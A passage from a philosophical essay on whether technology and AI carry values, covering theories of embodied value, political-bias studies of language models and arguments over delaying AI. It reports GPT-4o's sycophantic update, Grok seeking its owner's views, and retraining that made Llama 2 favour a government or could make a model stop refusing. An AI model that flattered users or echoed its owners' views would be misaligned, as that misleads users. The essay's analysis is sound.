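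An artefact's function may change, so Heyndels considers both what the first designer intended and what people later use it for. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite to be used to kill people, but this use helps explain why people kept making it. In Heyndels's central cases, an artefact carries a moral value because its original purpose and most of its later uses deserve the same moral judgement. If the original purpose was bad but most later uses are good, the value may change.

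Heyndels also recognises functions that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity without anyone in the tribe having planned or noticed it. Artefacts can play an unplanned part in harmful social systems too, as when cars designed with men in mind harm women. He says that an artefact in such a case goes against the value of fairness.

The difficulty is deciding which contributions count. Heyndels admits that almost everything contributes to many systems. A water bottle on a desk, for example, contributes to its owner's sports club and to the global economy. By that standard, the chairs in an unjust court would go against justice because the judges sit on them. He needs a further restriction. One possibility is that the design itself must make the injustice worse than some other practicable design would, which would count the cars but not the chairs.

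### What the thing makes easy

Michael Klenk, another philosopher of technology, thinks we should stop looking for values in a designer's intentions. Fabio Tollon sets out and extends Klenk's argument in *Artifacts and affordances* (2021). Klenk objects that if the designer's intentions fix an object's value, that value can never change, since nobody can go back and alter the intentions. It is also not always clear whose intentions count, because one engineer may design a device for one purpose and another may copy it exactly for a different purpose.

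Klenk proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has affordances for valuable actions. Affordances depend on the user. An adult can write at a desk, while an animal can shelter under it. But they aren't a matter of opinion. A glass of water is drinkable even when nobody in the room is thirsty.

Tollon agrees but thinks this leaves out too much psychology. The same path may be a way out of the forest for one walker and the way home for another, and it matters more to the second. Affordances also differ in how strongly they draw people towards an action, which he calls their force. An assault rifle and a small handgun can both kill, but he thinks the rifle more strongly draws its user towards killing. Defaults can have force too. When Britain began to enrol workers in pension schemes automatically, leaving them free to opt out, many more of them saved.

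This approach has a practical advantage, since researchers can observe what people do with a product without establishing what its designer was thinking. But Peterson and Spahn object that nature also changes what people can do. A chimpanzee can crack nuts with a rock, and if that is enough for embodying a value, the rock embodies one. "Embodies a value" would then mean little more than "is useful for something good", and no defender of neutrality denies that objects can be useful in this way. Tollon's idea of force lets us ignore the many things that an object makes barely possible, but it doesn't distinguish artefacts from rocks.

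### One speed bump, several answers

Suppose a council bolts a rubber speed bump to a residential street, and a racing club later buys it and fixes it to a track. On another street, tree roots have pushed up a ridge of the same shape. Van de Poel and Kroes discuss the racing track themselves, but most of the other answers in this table are inferences from each writer's conditions.

| Account | Condition for carrying a value | Bump in the street | Bump on the track | Ridge raised by roots |
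|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | The design settles a dispute | Yes, in favour of residents over fast drivers | No, there is no dispute to settle | No, nobody designed it |
| Van de Poel and Kroes | Designers aimed at the value and the design can achieve it | Yes, safety | Yes, but the value is not realised | No, nobody designed it |
| Miller | Features serve the value and have no other reasonable justification | Yes, safety | Doubtful, since sport now justifies the hump | No, it has no designed function |
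| Heyndels | Original purpose and most later uses deserve the same judgement | Yes, safety | Perhaps not, if racing becomes the main use | No, nobody made it for a purpose |
| Klenk and Tollon | The thing makes valuable actions possible or likelier | Yes, careful driving | Yes, but the value is now skilful driving | Apparently yes |

The accounts all give the same answer about the ordinary bump in the street. They differ on the track because some give more weight to an artefact's origin and others to its present use. The affordance account differs from the rest on the ridge. The ridge slows cars just as effectively as the bump, so anyone who denies that it carries a value must think that a value requires both a maker and an effect.

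### Harm that nobody intended

In a widely watched video from 2009, an HP camera meant to follow faces tracks a white woman but not a black man. The camera could do this without any engineer having wanted it. It therefore doesn't meet van de Poel and Kroes's conditions for embodying racism, although they leave open whether there are other ways to embody a value.

Miller thinks such failures can reveal tacit judgements about whose needs matter. He compares the camera with early colour film, which captured many shades of light skin but few of dark skin. Photo laboratories calibrated their colours with a picture of a white woman. A tacit judgement plausibly explains a standard that a whole industry uses for years, but it is a less convincing explanation for a single fault in a new product, which the company may just have tested on too few people.

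Heyndels's wording suits both cases better. We can say that the camera goes against fairness because it works worse for some people than for others and a better design was possible. We can say this without guessing what the engineers believed. The wording also allows for blame, since Heyndels thinks designers are sometimes at fault for their ignorance.

### A design that people use against its purpose

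Pitt imagines manufacturers responding to Moses's bridges by selling lower, cheaper buses that take black passengers to the beach. Miller leaves open whether the bridges would still embody racism. On van de Poel and Kroes's account they would, as long as they could still keep people out in some circumstances, but that racism would not be realised in practice. Klenk would look at what the bridges now made easier or harder.

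Both answers are reasonable because they address different questions. A historian who wants to know what Moses was doing needs to know the bridge's origin. A transport department deciding whether to replace it needs to know which vehicles can get through today. Heyndels tries to answer both questions by counting the original purpose together with later uses. But counting later uses partly supports the defenders of neutrality, because part of the value then depends on what users do after the builder has finished.

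### Is it only shorthand for talk about people?

A defender of neutrality may say that all these accounts indirectly describe people. Tollon argues against van de Poel and Kroes that if a value comes from the designers' intentions, it seems to be in the designers' heads, and we gain nothing by locating it in the dike. In their introduction to the 2014 collection, Kroes and Verbeek describe a broader objection. Traditional ethics judges people and their acts, so calling a speed bump good is a category mistake, like calling a number heavy. They note that this objection applies equally to calling the bump neutral.

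The shorthand objection succeeds in some cases. While the ban on buses was in force, it was enough to explain why there were no buses on the parkways, and the height of the bridges added little. The objection fails for the subway. An explanation of why a woman in a wheelchair can't reach a platform today has to mention the stairs. Saying that the original planners gave little thought to wheelchair users isn't enough, because those planners died long ago and the current managers would like her to be able to reach it.

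A neutralist can reply that the stairs are a cause, not a value, but the two sides already agree about most of the facts. Both accept that the planners' priorities shaped the station, and that it still favours the passengers those priorities favoured, whatever the present managers want. "Embodied value" is a reasonable name for this combination. Someone who dislikes the name can use a longer description, but it would still have to include the station. Using the name doesn't excuse anybody, since Heyndels traces the values in artefacts to what people intended or culpably overlooked.

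### What would count as evidence

Pitt was entitled to ask for evidence, but a value needn't be visible to everyone who looks at a blueprint. Heyndels observes that whether the social network X promotes its owner's posts is a fact about its code, but only someone who can program could find it there. Miller adds that scientists rarely rely on observation alone. Without a theory to interpret what he saw, J. J. Thomson could have reported little more than how water drops behave near charged plates when he discovered the electron.

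Design documents are the easiest place to start. Miller mentions a computer game for teaching girls to program, whose documents list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Such documents alone show only what the designers intended. Testers would still have to find out whether the game interests girls and teaches them anything.

Comparison with other designs is often more informative. Koppelman's measurement of eleven feet meant little until Campanella measured bridges on other parkways. If those bridges had been equally low, the height would have reflected the customs of parkway builders rather than anything particular to Moses. Moses's bridges were lower, so the next step is to check the ordinary explanations for the difference, such as cost, terrain and appearance.

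It also helps to separate an object's effects from those of the rules around it. If New York lifted the ban on buses and they still couldn't pass under the bridges, the bridges would be keeping them out. By contrast, dropping the insurer's discount for step counts would remove most of the disadvantage, so the disadvantage comes mostly from the rule. Similarly, if an effect persists among users with very different aims, the design is probably part of the cause.

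To judge whether a speed bump embodies safety, we would look at the council's reasons for installing it and at speeds and accidents on the street before and after. We would also check whether drivers who don't care about safety slow down, and whether they do so when no police are around. If drivers braked at the bump and then raced to make up the time, causing more accidents, the bump would not embody safety despite the council's good intentions, just as the faulty pacemaker does not embody the saving of lives.

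## Do AI systems carry the values of those who make and fund them?

We can study an AI model much as we would study a speed bump, by looking at what its makers chose and then at what it does. Both steps are harder with AI because hundreds of people make the choices, mostly in private, and a model's answers vary with the wording of the question.

Ibo van de Poel developed an account of embodied value with Peter Kroes and later extended it to AI. He argues that an AI system includes the program, the people who run it, the rules they follow, and the coded rules that constrain the software. This suits chatbots, because two companies can rent the same model, give it different instructions and get products that behave differently. Anyone who examined only the model's parameters would miss some of the values in the product.

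### Where people make choices

Developers first choose the text a model learns from. Much of this choice happens by default, since they take what they can copy cheaply from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues point out in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) that reputable publishers are making their work harder to copy while governments give their news away. A developer who collects free text will therefore collect a lot of government news.

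Feedback during training can also carry values into a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Staff first train the model on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then score its own answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety, popularity with users and agreement with the company's written principles. Someone has to decide how much each score counts. An engineer may see raising the weight on popularity as a technical adjustment, but it makes pleasing people more important relative to being right. When another model writes the ideal answers, its leanings can also pass into the new model without anyone deciding that they should.

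OpenAI calls its written principles the Model Spec. A document like this is good evidence of what a company intends, but it affects the model only through training, where scores based on it compete with the other scores.

Companies give a finished model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users usually don't see. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Elon Musk's company xAI used the system prompt in July 2025 to instruct its model Grok 4 not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. A company can rewrite a prompt in minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer.

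Rules about which requests to block also involve values. Refusing to explain how to culture a dangerous virus puts public safety ahead of the user's curiosity. Refusing to discuss an election may spare the company complaints but leave a voter less informed. Companies have rules about when to withhold a model, too. Until the spring of 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and a model's personality was not a reason to block one.

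Finally, a company has to decide what counts as an improvement. OpenAI tests new versions on a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and how they use the product. If a company treats longer conversations as a success, a model that keeps people talking will look better than one that answers in a sentence.

### Two cases from the companies' own accounts

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

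OpenAI traces part of the problem to a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that this score and other changes together weakened the effect of the main score, which had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it, so the company went ahead, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, so a measure of popularity had outweighed one of the company's written principles.

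OpenAI doesn't mention revenue. Its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says only that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A firm that sells subscriptions has a commercial reason to please its users, so we would expect it to trust their approval over its testers' doubts. But engineers with no interest in profit might also trust numbers more than hunches. The case therefore clearly shows that a measure of customer satisfaction shaped the model, but it is weaker evidence about why the company relied on that measure.

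Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, people noticed that it sometimes searched for the opinion of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, before giving one. xAI confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The company explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company".

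Willison had found nothing about Musk in the system prompt. His best guess was that the model had connected being built by xAI with Musk's ownership of the company. xAI then added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. It also said the behaviour was not what it wanted from "a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

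If xAI's explanation is right, an owner's opinions influenced a model's answers although nobody had told it to consult them. *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, however, describes Musk's deliberate efforts to make Grok challenge what he considers the technology industry's "woke" orthodoxy. Training with that aim might have made the model more likely to use his views as a guide, but the company did not say so, and outsiders cannot inspect the training.

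### Comparing models by maker, country and language

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), by Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East to test whether models generally resemble their makers. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in early 2026.

The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures in each of the six official UN languages it supported. They didn't ask for political opinions directly because models answer such questions inconsistently. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how the writer probably felt about the person. Claude, Anthropic's model, rated its own description of Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance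 secrets, as neutral.

American models writing in English described Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favorably. That comparison mixes the effect of the country with the effect of the language, but American models that all wrote in English also differed from one another. Google's Gemini described people linked with inclusion and sustainability more favorably, while xAI's Grok did so for people linked with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

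The study's title claims more than these results establish. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, which few people would have predicted from the companies' reputations. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because developers reveal too little about how they build their models. Each model also graded its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from the grading. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects may be relatively small in isolation but could matter because so many people will use these systems (Dolan, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026).

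A more direct test of a developer's influence is to compare a model before and after the developer trains it to hold conversations. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven pairs of small models from seven companies: four Chinese, two American and one French. They wrote 79 short scenarios about conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has strayed into its airspace. They asked the models which country had acted more justifiably, then which had acted less justifiably, and swapped the countries' roles.

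Before the conversational training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, all three Western models were less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models were more favourable. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose odds of siding with China rose from roughly even to about 18 to 1. It also favoured an invented country called Zhaodong over one called Bretherland, so memorised facts about the real China cannot fully explain its preference.

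Six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. In a test that also counts the size of each change, the probability falls to about three in a hundred. Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side, and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, moved slightly against China. Bladon and Bent say they cannot tell whether a company intended its model's lean or produced it by accident while training for something else, such as politeness.

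A model's values can also come from people who neither made nor funded it. Waight and colleagues searched a public collection of training text for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only about an eighth of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had already spread elsewhere.

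To test whether such text affects a model, they gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained one answered that it was a democratic country. Training on other Chinese text also made the model's answers more favourable to the government, but less so.

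The researchers then turned to commercial models. They put the same questions about China to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English, and nine assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. The team also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

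People who write in a language may be fonder of the country where most of its speakers live, which could explain part of this pattern. But that would not explain why scripted news changed Llama 2's answers more than other Chinese news on the same topics and dates did. Solomon Messing, a member of the team, has since repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

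Pope Leo XIV's list of those who give technology its character leaves out an important group, the people who write or control the text that models learn from. The Chinese government is in that group, though it did not devise, finance or regulate GPT-3.5 and need not have used it.

Waight and colleagues emphasise this text, while Bladon and Bent attribute national leanings to the training that follows. Both can be right, because the text may make a model answer differently in different languages, and the developer may then shift its answers in all of them. Bladon and Bent also accept that their questions may miss leanings that models have before conversational training.

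### How much depends on the wording

Models are less consistent than people with firm political convictions, who usually keep their views when a pollster rephrases the question. Bladon and Bent based their main results on only 31 of their 79 scenarios because, in the other 48, models too often leaned towards the same country both when asked who was more justified and when asked who was less justified. This suggests that the models were reacting to something other than the merits. When the researchers accepted a lower standard of consistency, 75 scenarios qualified and the direction of the results did not change.

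Small changes of phrasing made little difference to the strongest leanings. Across three other versions of the question, Qwen's answers still favoured China and those of Mistral, a French model, still went against it, though the strength of the leaning varied by up to about 30%. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible reduced Qwen's leaning by 56% on one question and 36% on the other. Similarly, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) found in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* that simple instructions to avoid bias had a limited effect when models were asked about historical events that different countries interpret differently.

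Asking for reasons had a larger effect. When Bladon and Bent had each model write a sentence or two of explanation before choosing, Qwen's odds of favouring China fell from about 18 to 1 to little more than 2 to 1, and its actual choices split almost evenly. Google's Gemma turned much more strongly against China. Language mattered too. Mistral's model was unfavourable to France in English and mildly favourable in French, but it so seldom gave a permitted answer in English that the comparison is unreliable. Willison noted that Grok could respond very differently when a user replaced "who do you" with "who should one".

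It is therefore risky to infer from one questionnaire that a model "believes" something. But an artefact can embody a value without believing anything, if its design makes some answers more likely across the various ways people ask. Qwen leaned towards China under several wordings of a forced choice, but a user who asks it to explain its answer may see little of this. Another Chinese model, Baichuan 2, had a leaning too small to distinguish from zero.

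De Bie thinks no company could remove the values altogether. He told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because every answer emphasises some things over others. He is probably right that no description of a politician would strike everyone as neutral. But people who disagree about what is neutral can still agree that some answers are more partisan than others. Musk's admirers and critics could both accept, for example, that a chatbot shouldn't look up his opinion before answering.

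### If nobody designed the values, whose are they?

In paragraph 98 of his encyclical, Leo describes AI models as grown and not designed in detail. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed when he spoke at the presentation of the encyclical. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he contrasts models with aeroplanes, which engineers understand because they designed every part. Models, he says, "are grown", and remain in important ways mysterious even to the people who train them. A developer could use this as a defence:

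1. A value in a product belongs to its makers only if they chose it.
2. AI developers choose a training process and do not choose the behaviour that results.
3. So the values in an AI model do not belong to its developers.

The claim about training is only partly true. In the same speech, Olah treats "what character we choose" for these systems as a question for society at large, which assumes that their character can be chosen. Developers decide how behaviour is scored in training, examine the resulting system and decide whether to release it, even though they don't write each behaviour.

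Dog breeders are in a similar position. They produced the pug by choosing flat-faced parents, not by designing it gene by gene. They chose those parents because judges gave them prizes and buyers found them appealing. Many of the resulting dogs struggle to breathe, which no breeder wanted. Whether the breathing problems are the breeders' doing depends on whether we care about what they intended, what they caused or what they should have prevented.

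On Van de Poel's account, an AI system, like a sea dike, embodies a value only if its designers aimed at that value. A system that picks up values from its surroundings therefore embodies none of them at first. He considers a recommendation program meant to serve customers that ends up showing them only opinions they already hold. In his view, the program fails to embody truth, but it doesn't embody untruth, because nobody designed it to mislead. By the same reasoning, the April version of GPT-4o failed to embody honesty but did not embody flattery.

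An account based on intention lets us distinguish a company that wants its chatbot to repeat the owner's opinions from one that is dismayed that it does. But it may also let a company escape responsibility by not checking what its chatbot says. Outsiders also rarely have good evidence of what a company intended. Bladon and Bent could measure Qwen's leaning but could not discover whether Alibaba had wanted it.

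Van de Poel adds that an AI system that changes as it learns can lose a value its designers gave it. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, he argues that such systems are harder to control than older technologies. Most chatbots' parameters stay the same between releases, but retraining can have a similar effect. For example, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o in a way that limited flattery, then partly undid this with an update.

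Developers clearly cause many of a model's values, but other people help to cause them too. Qwen leaned towards China only after Alibaba's conversational training. GPT-4o's excessive flattery appeared with one update, and OpenAI dealt with it by restoring an earlier version. But users who rewarded agreeable answers helped to cause that flattery, and Chinese officials who scripted the news helped to cause GPT-3.5's kinder answers in Chinese. If a model's values belonged to everyone who helped to cause them, they would belong to millions of people, most of whom did not know they were contributing. Tracing causes is more useful for working out who could change the model than for deciding whose values it carries.

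Negligence falls between the two. It holds developers responsible for a value if they should have foreseen it and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. The case against OpenAI is strong, because it released the update without a test for flattery even though it had discussed the risk "for a while", its principles discouraged flattery and some of its testers had doubts. xAI has a better excuse if nobody had told Grok to consult Musk, because it would have been hard to foresee that a model would look up its owner's opinions. xAI would not have that excuse if a later model did the same.

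Developers' responsibility for the influence of state media on their models has grown over time. A developer in 2022 might reasonably not have known how much scripted news its training text contained. Waight and colleagues have since published their results and method, so a developer can now check its models in several languages before release. Van de Poel similarly argues that when a system keeps producing a harm, its designers acquire a duty to redesign it and can no longer excuse themselves by saying they never intended the harm.

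A charge of negligence requires some standard of reasonable care. Engineers have had centuries to agree on how carefully to test a bridge, but there is much less agreement about how many languages, topics and phrasings a company should test before it releases a chatbot. A developer can also be negligent without sharing the values its system expresses. OpenAI, for example, can be responsible for its chatbot's flattery even if nobody at the company admired flattery.

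The second step of the argument for restraint needs only this, since makers can be responsible for what their technology becomes even if they didn't want that outcome. Developers aren't excused because models are grown, since a developer who can't predict how a model will turn out has more reason to examine it before releasing it.

### What funders want AI to do

A model could treat every country and politician fairly and still serve its funders' interests, because someone has decided what kind of work it should do. The economist Daron Acemoglu makes this point in Social Europe, in his reply to the encyclical. He thinks Leo should have asked what AI is for. In his view, the whole industry has settled on imitating human abilities and automating human tasks, when it could be building tools that help people do what they cannot do alone. An electrician could use AI to diagnose a fault, a nurse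 to interpret symptoms, and a teacher to adapt a lesson to each pupil.

He gives two reasons for preferring such tools. The first is that people learn from a few examples and from each other, while AI finds patterns in enormous quantities of data, so using one to imitate the other wastes the strengths of both. He compares this to a basketball coach telling Michael Jordan to play like his teammates. The second is that four decades of digital automation, he argues, concentrated the gains at the top, removed many middle-skill jobs and did disappointingly little for productivity. He expects worse from AI, a more powerful technology in the hands of fewer companies, especially for poor countries where a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty.

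His point about differing strengths is the weaker of the two. It depends partly on what AI cannot do, and he says that models have yet to show genuine creativity, which recent progress has made hard to defend. As machines get better at more of the work people do, imitation becomes less wasteful. The argument about distribution doesn't have this weakness, since a machine that does a job perfectly may still leave the person who used to do it without an income. A critic could reply that trade and weaker unions also contributed to the inequality of recent decades, and that governments could tax the gains from AI and share them. Acemoglu answers that redistribution has a poor record of keeping pace with automation.

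It is also unclear how much the technology itself determines whether AI helps workers or replaces them. A hospital could use a program that reads scans to give its radiologists a second opinion, or to employ fewer radiologists. Luise Freese would call this a question about who controls the hospital. But developers do influence the outcome. Training will favour independence if they score a model on how often it finishes a task alone, but if they score a doctor and a model working together, it will favour explanations the doctor can check and warnings about uncertain cases. The people who pay for the training can decide which score matters.

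Employers also fund AI developers by buying their products. Many employers want to spend less on wages, so a developer may build replacements for workers because its customers ask for them. Acemoglu puts more weight on the beliefs of the few people in charge of AI. He writes that they hold "an ideology of control" and are convinced that machines are uniformly better than humans. His article gives no measurements to support this, and there is less evidence that funders steer AI towards automation than that developers affect a model's politics.

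Olah, who runs a research team at one of these companies, doesn't fit Acemoglu's description very well. He told an audience at the Vatican that AI may displace human labour on a very large scale, and that supporting the people who lose their jobs would then be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". But he spoke of displacement as something that might happen and that the world should prepare for. Acemoglu would say that Olah's company and its rivals help decide whether it happens each time they choose what to train a model to do.

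## Does it follow that developers should slow down?

A developer that is responsible for the values in its model has a reason to get them right. Whether it also has a reason to take longer depends partly on what those values are. Suppose a town has half built a sea dike and the autumn storms are approaching. If van de Poel and Kroes are right, the dike won't be neutral because it will embody safety, and that value is a reason to finish it quickly.

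A technology's bad values don't automatically favour delay either. An engineer whose employer wants a gas chamber should refuse to build it, not ask for another year. So even if technology isn't neutral, that alone doesn't show that anyone should slow down. It may be a reason to build sooner, to build something else or to build nothing.

### Good values and the cost of waiting

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of digital technology, rejects neutrality but is optimistic about AI. In *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral* (2023), he calls every technology "double-charged", meaning that its design pulls towards both good and evil, though not necessarily equally. He thinks the pull towards good is much stronger in AI and other digital technologies, which he compares to a Swiss Army knife rather than a bayonet. He therefore treats harmful AI as "an exception to be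 rectified, rather than the rule to be stopped".

Floridi separates this idea from dual use in a version of the article for OEB Insights, an education website. Calling nuclear power dual-use describes what people can do with it, while calling it double-charged is a moral judgment. A supporter and a critic of nuclear weapons could agree on both descriptions and still disagree about which charge is stronger. Floridi's optimism about AI therefore needs its own evidence. It might be justified for a spam filter but not for a model that can plan a cyberattack.

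Floridi also limits his praise to properly designed technologies. He calls it irresponsible to try out driverless cars or chatbots on the public to see what happens. A company that took this seriously would sometimes have to postpone a launch, even if it believed AI was good on the whole.

Techno-optimists reply that delay also harms people. If AI could help find a cure a year sooner, waiting that year would mean that some people die whom the cure would have saved, although nobody will know which ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. He thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of them. If he is right about what such AI could do, this is a strong reason to develop it quickly, whether or not the AI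 is neutral.

### A neutral thing can be too dangerous to build

Bostrom also made one of the best-known arguments for caution. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a drawn ball back.

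Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks us to imagine that Szilard had instead found a way to make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret, and others would soon have discovered it anyway. Governments could not realistically have confiscated all the world's glass. Sooner or later some extortionist or nihilist would have destroyed a city.

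Glass, metal and batteries are about as neutral as objects can be. Nobody designed them to kill, and most people use them harmlessly. But a physicist who discovered how to combine them into a weapon of mass destruction would have an overwhelming reason not to publish the method. Restraint can therefore be right even if the technology is value-neutral.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop every small group from doing something forbidden, or reliably cooperate when their own security is at stake. Human motives are also so varied that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population,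 or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

Nick Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, not that it is true. We can infer little from human survival so far, since we would expect it if there were no black balls (technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them) and also if we had merely been lucky. In AI, a black ball might be a model that can teach an amateur to make a highly contagious and deadly virus. The model's own values would offer little protection once someone had copied its parameters and trained it to stop refusing.

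Miller thinks that whether artefacts are neutral affects what people may morally build. He imagines the survivors of a zombie plague deciding whether to build death camps with gas chambers. He argues that if artefacts are neutral, the survivors may build the camps as a precaution and judge only their use, but if the camps embody evil, nobody should build them even in an emergency. He adds that expected misuse is a weaker reason not to build something, because a neutralist has to weigh it against possible good uses.

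But a reason can still be strong after it is weighed against others. Szilard's imaginary bomb might be useful for digging canals, but that would count for almost nothing against the loss of a city. Miller's limits also concern what to build, not when, and he says that people should generally prefer technologies with good values. His argument therefore supports a ban on a few things but gives no reason to go slowly with the rest.

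He is more persuasive about how a belief in neutrality affects engineers. He quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who admitted exploiting technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks. Speer thought the apparent neutrality of technology had left them without scruples. Engineers who believe that only users make moral choices may never ask whether their work is too dangerous, even though they could ask this without giving up that belief.

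### The premises that matter

A sound argument for delay needs to go something like this:

1. Going ahead at full speed carries a real chance of harm that is very great or that nobody could undo.
2. A delay would reduce that chance, because people would use the time to make the technology safer or to prepare for it.
3. Changing the design without delaying would not reduce it as much.
4. The reduction is worth more than the delay costs.
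5. So the builders should delay.

None of these steps is about neutrality, and each can be true of some AI systems but not others. The flattery in GPT-4o was a reason to delay one launch for more tests, but a poor argument for slower progress in general, because OpenAI could restore the old version. By contrast, a company cannot take back the parameters of a model that can design viruses once it has published them.

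The second premise is easy to overlook. Pacing limits how fast capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up, so it makes sense only if that work takes place and succeeds. A year of slower progress is worth far more if researchers learn to detect a model's hidden aims in that time than if everyone just waits.

The claim that technology isn't neutral best supports the third premise. Like the stairs in the New York subway, an AI system may be very hard to replace once courts and hospitals depend on it, so it may be much easier to get its values right before they adopt it. This is a reason to adopt systems more slowly when they will be hard to replace. It's a weaker reason to delay research or the release of an app that its owner can quickly change.

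Pope Leo XIV relies on something like the second premise. In paragraph 106 he justifies slower adoption by the "frequent imbalance" between fast technological growth and the slower development of norms, safeguards and institutions. He could have made this point without denying that technology is neutral. In paragraph 107 he also wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

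In *RTMH* (2026), a newsletter commentary on the encyclical, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this would lead to obstruction. He thinks that a slower spread of AI "helps no one" and that Leo gives no reason for treating AI differently from other technologies. The second complaint is fair, since people could ask for more consultation about almost anything. The first goes too far, because waiting for questions is worthwhile when the answers can still change the system. For example, if a benefits office waits to use a program until claimants can appeal against its decisions, the people it would have wrongly refused are better off.

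### What a year is worth

The fourth premise requires a calculation. Suppose a year's delay loses 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would destroy 500. The expected gain from delay is the reduction in the chance of catastrophe multiplied by 500, so the reduction must exceed 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points, to justify the delay. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.7% would be enough, since the expected gain is 1.5 units, but cutting it to 4.9% would gain only half a unit.

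The case for slowing down depends only on how much delay would reduce the risk, so someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still oppose delay because she doubts that waiting would make it any safer.

The necessary cut in risk depends on the harms assumed. If a year without AI does 5 units of harm, because AI would have cured a major disease, the cut rises to 1 percentage point. If the delay does 1 unit of harm and the catastrophe only 50, it is 2 points. If we count the people who would otherwise have lived in future centuries and put the catastrophe's harm at 50,000 units, a cut of 0.002 points is enough. Counted in actual lives, a year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths, the total if AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. Human extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, 132 times as many, so the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction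 by about three quarters of a percentage point.

Bostrom does a more elaborate version of this calculation in his 2026 paper. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once rather than never increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

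Since "now or never" is seldom the real choice, Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety improves. The best waiting time in his basic model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

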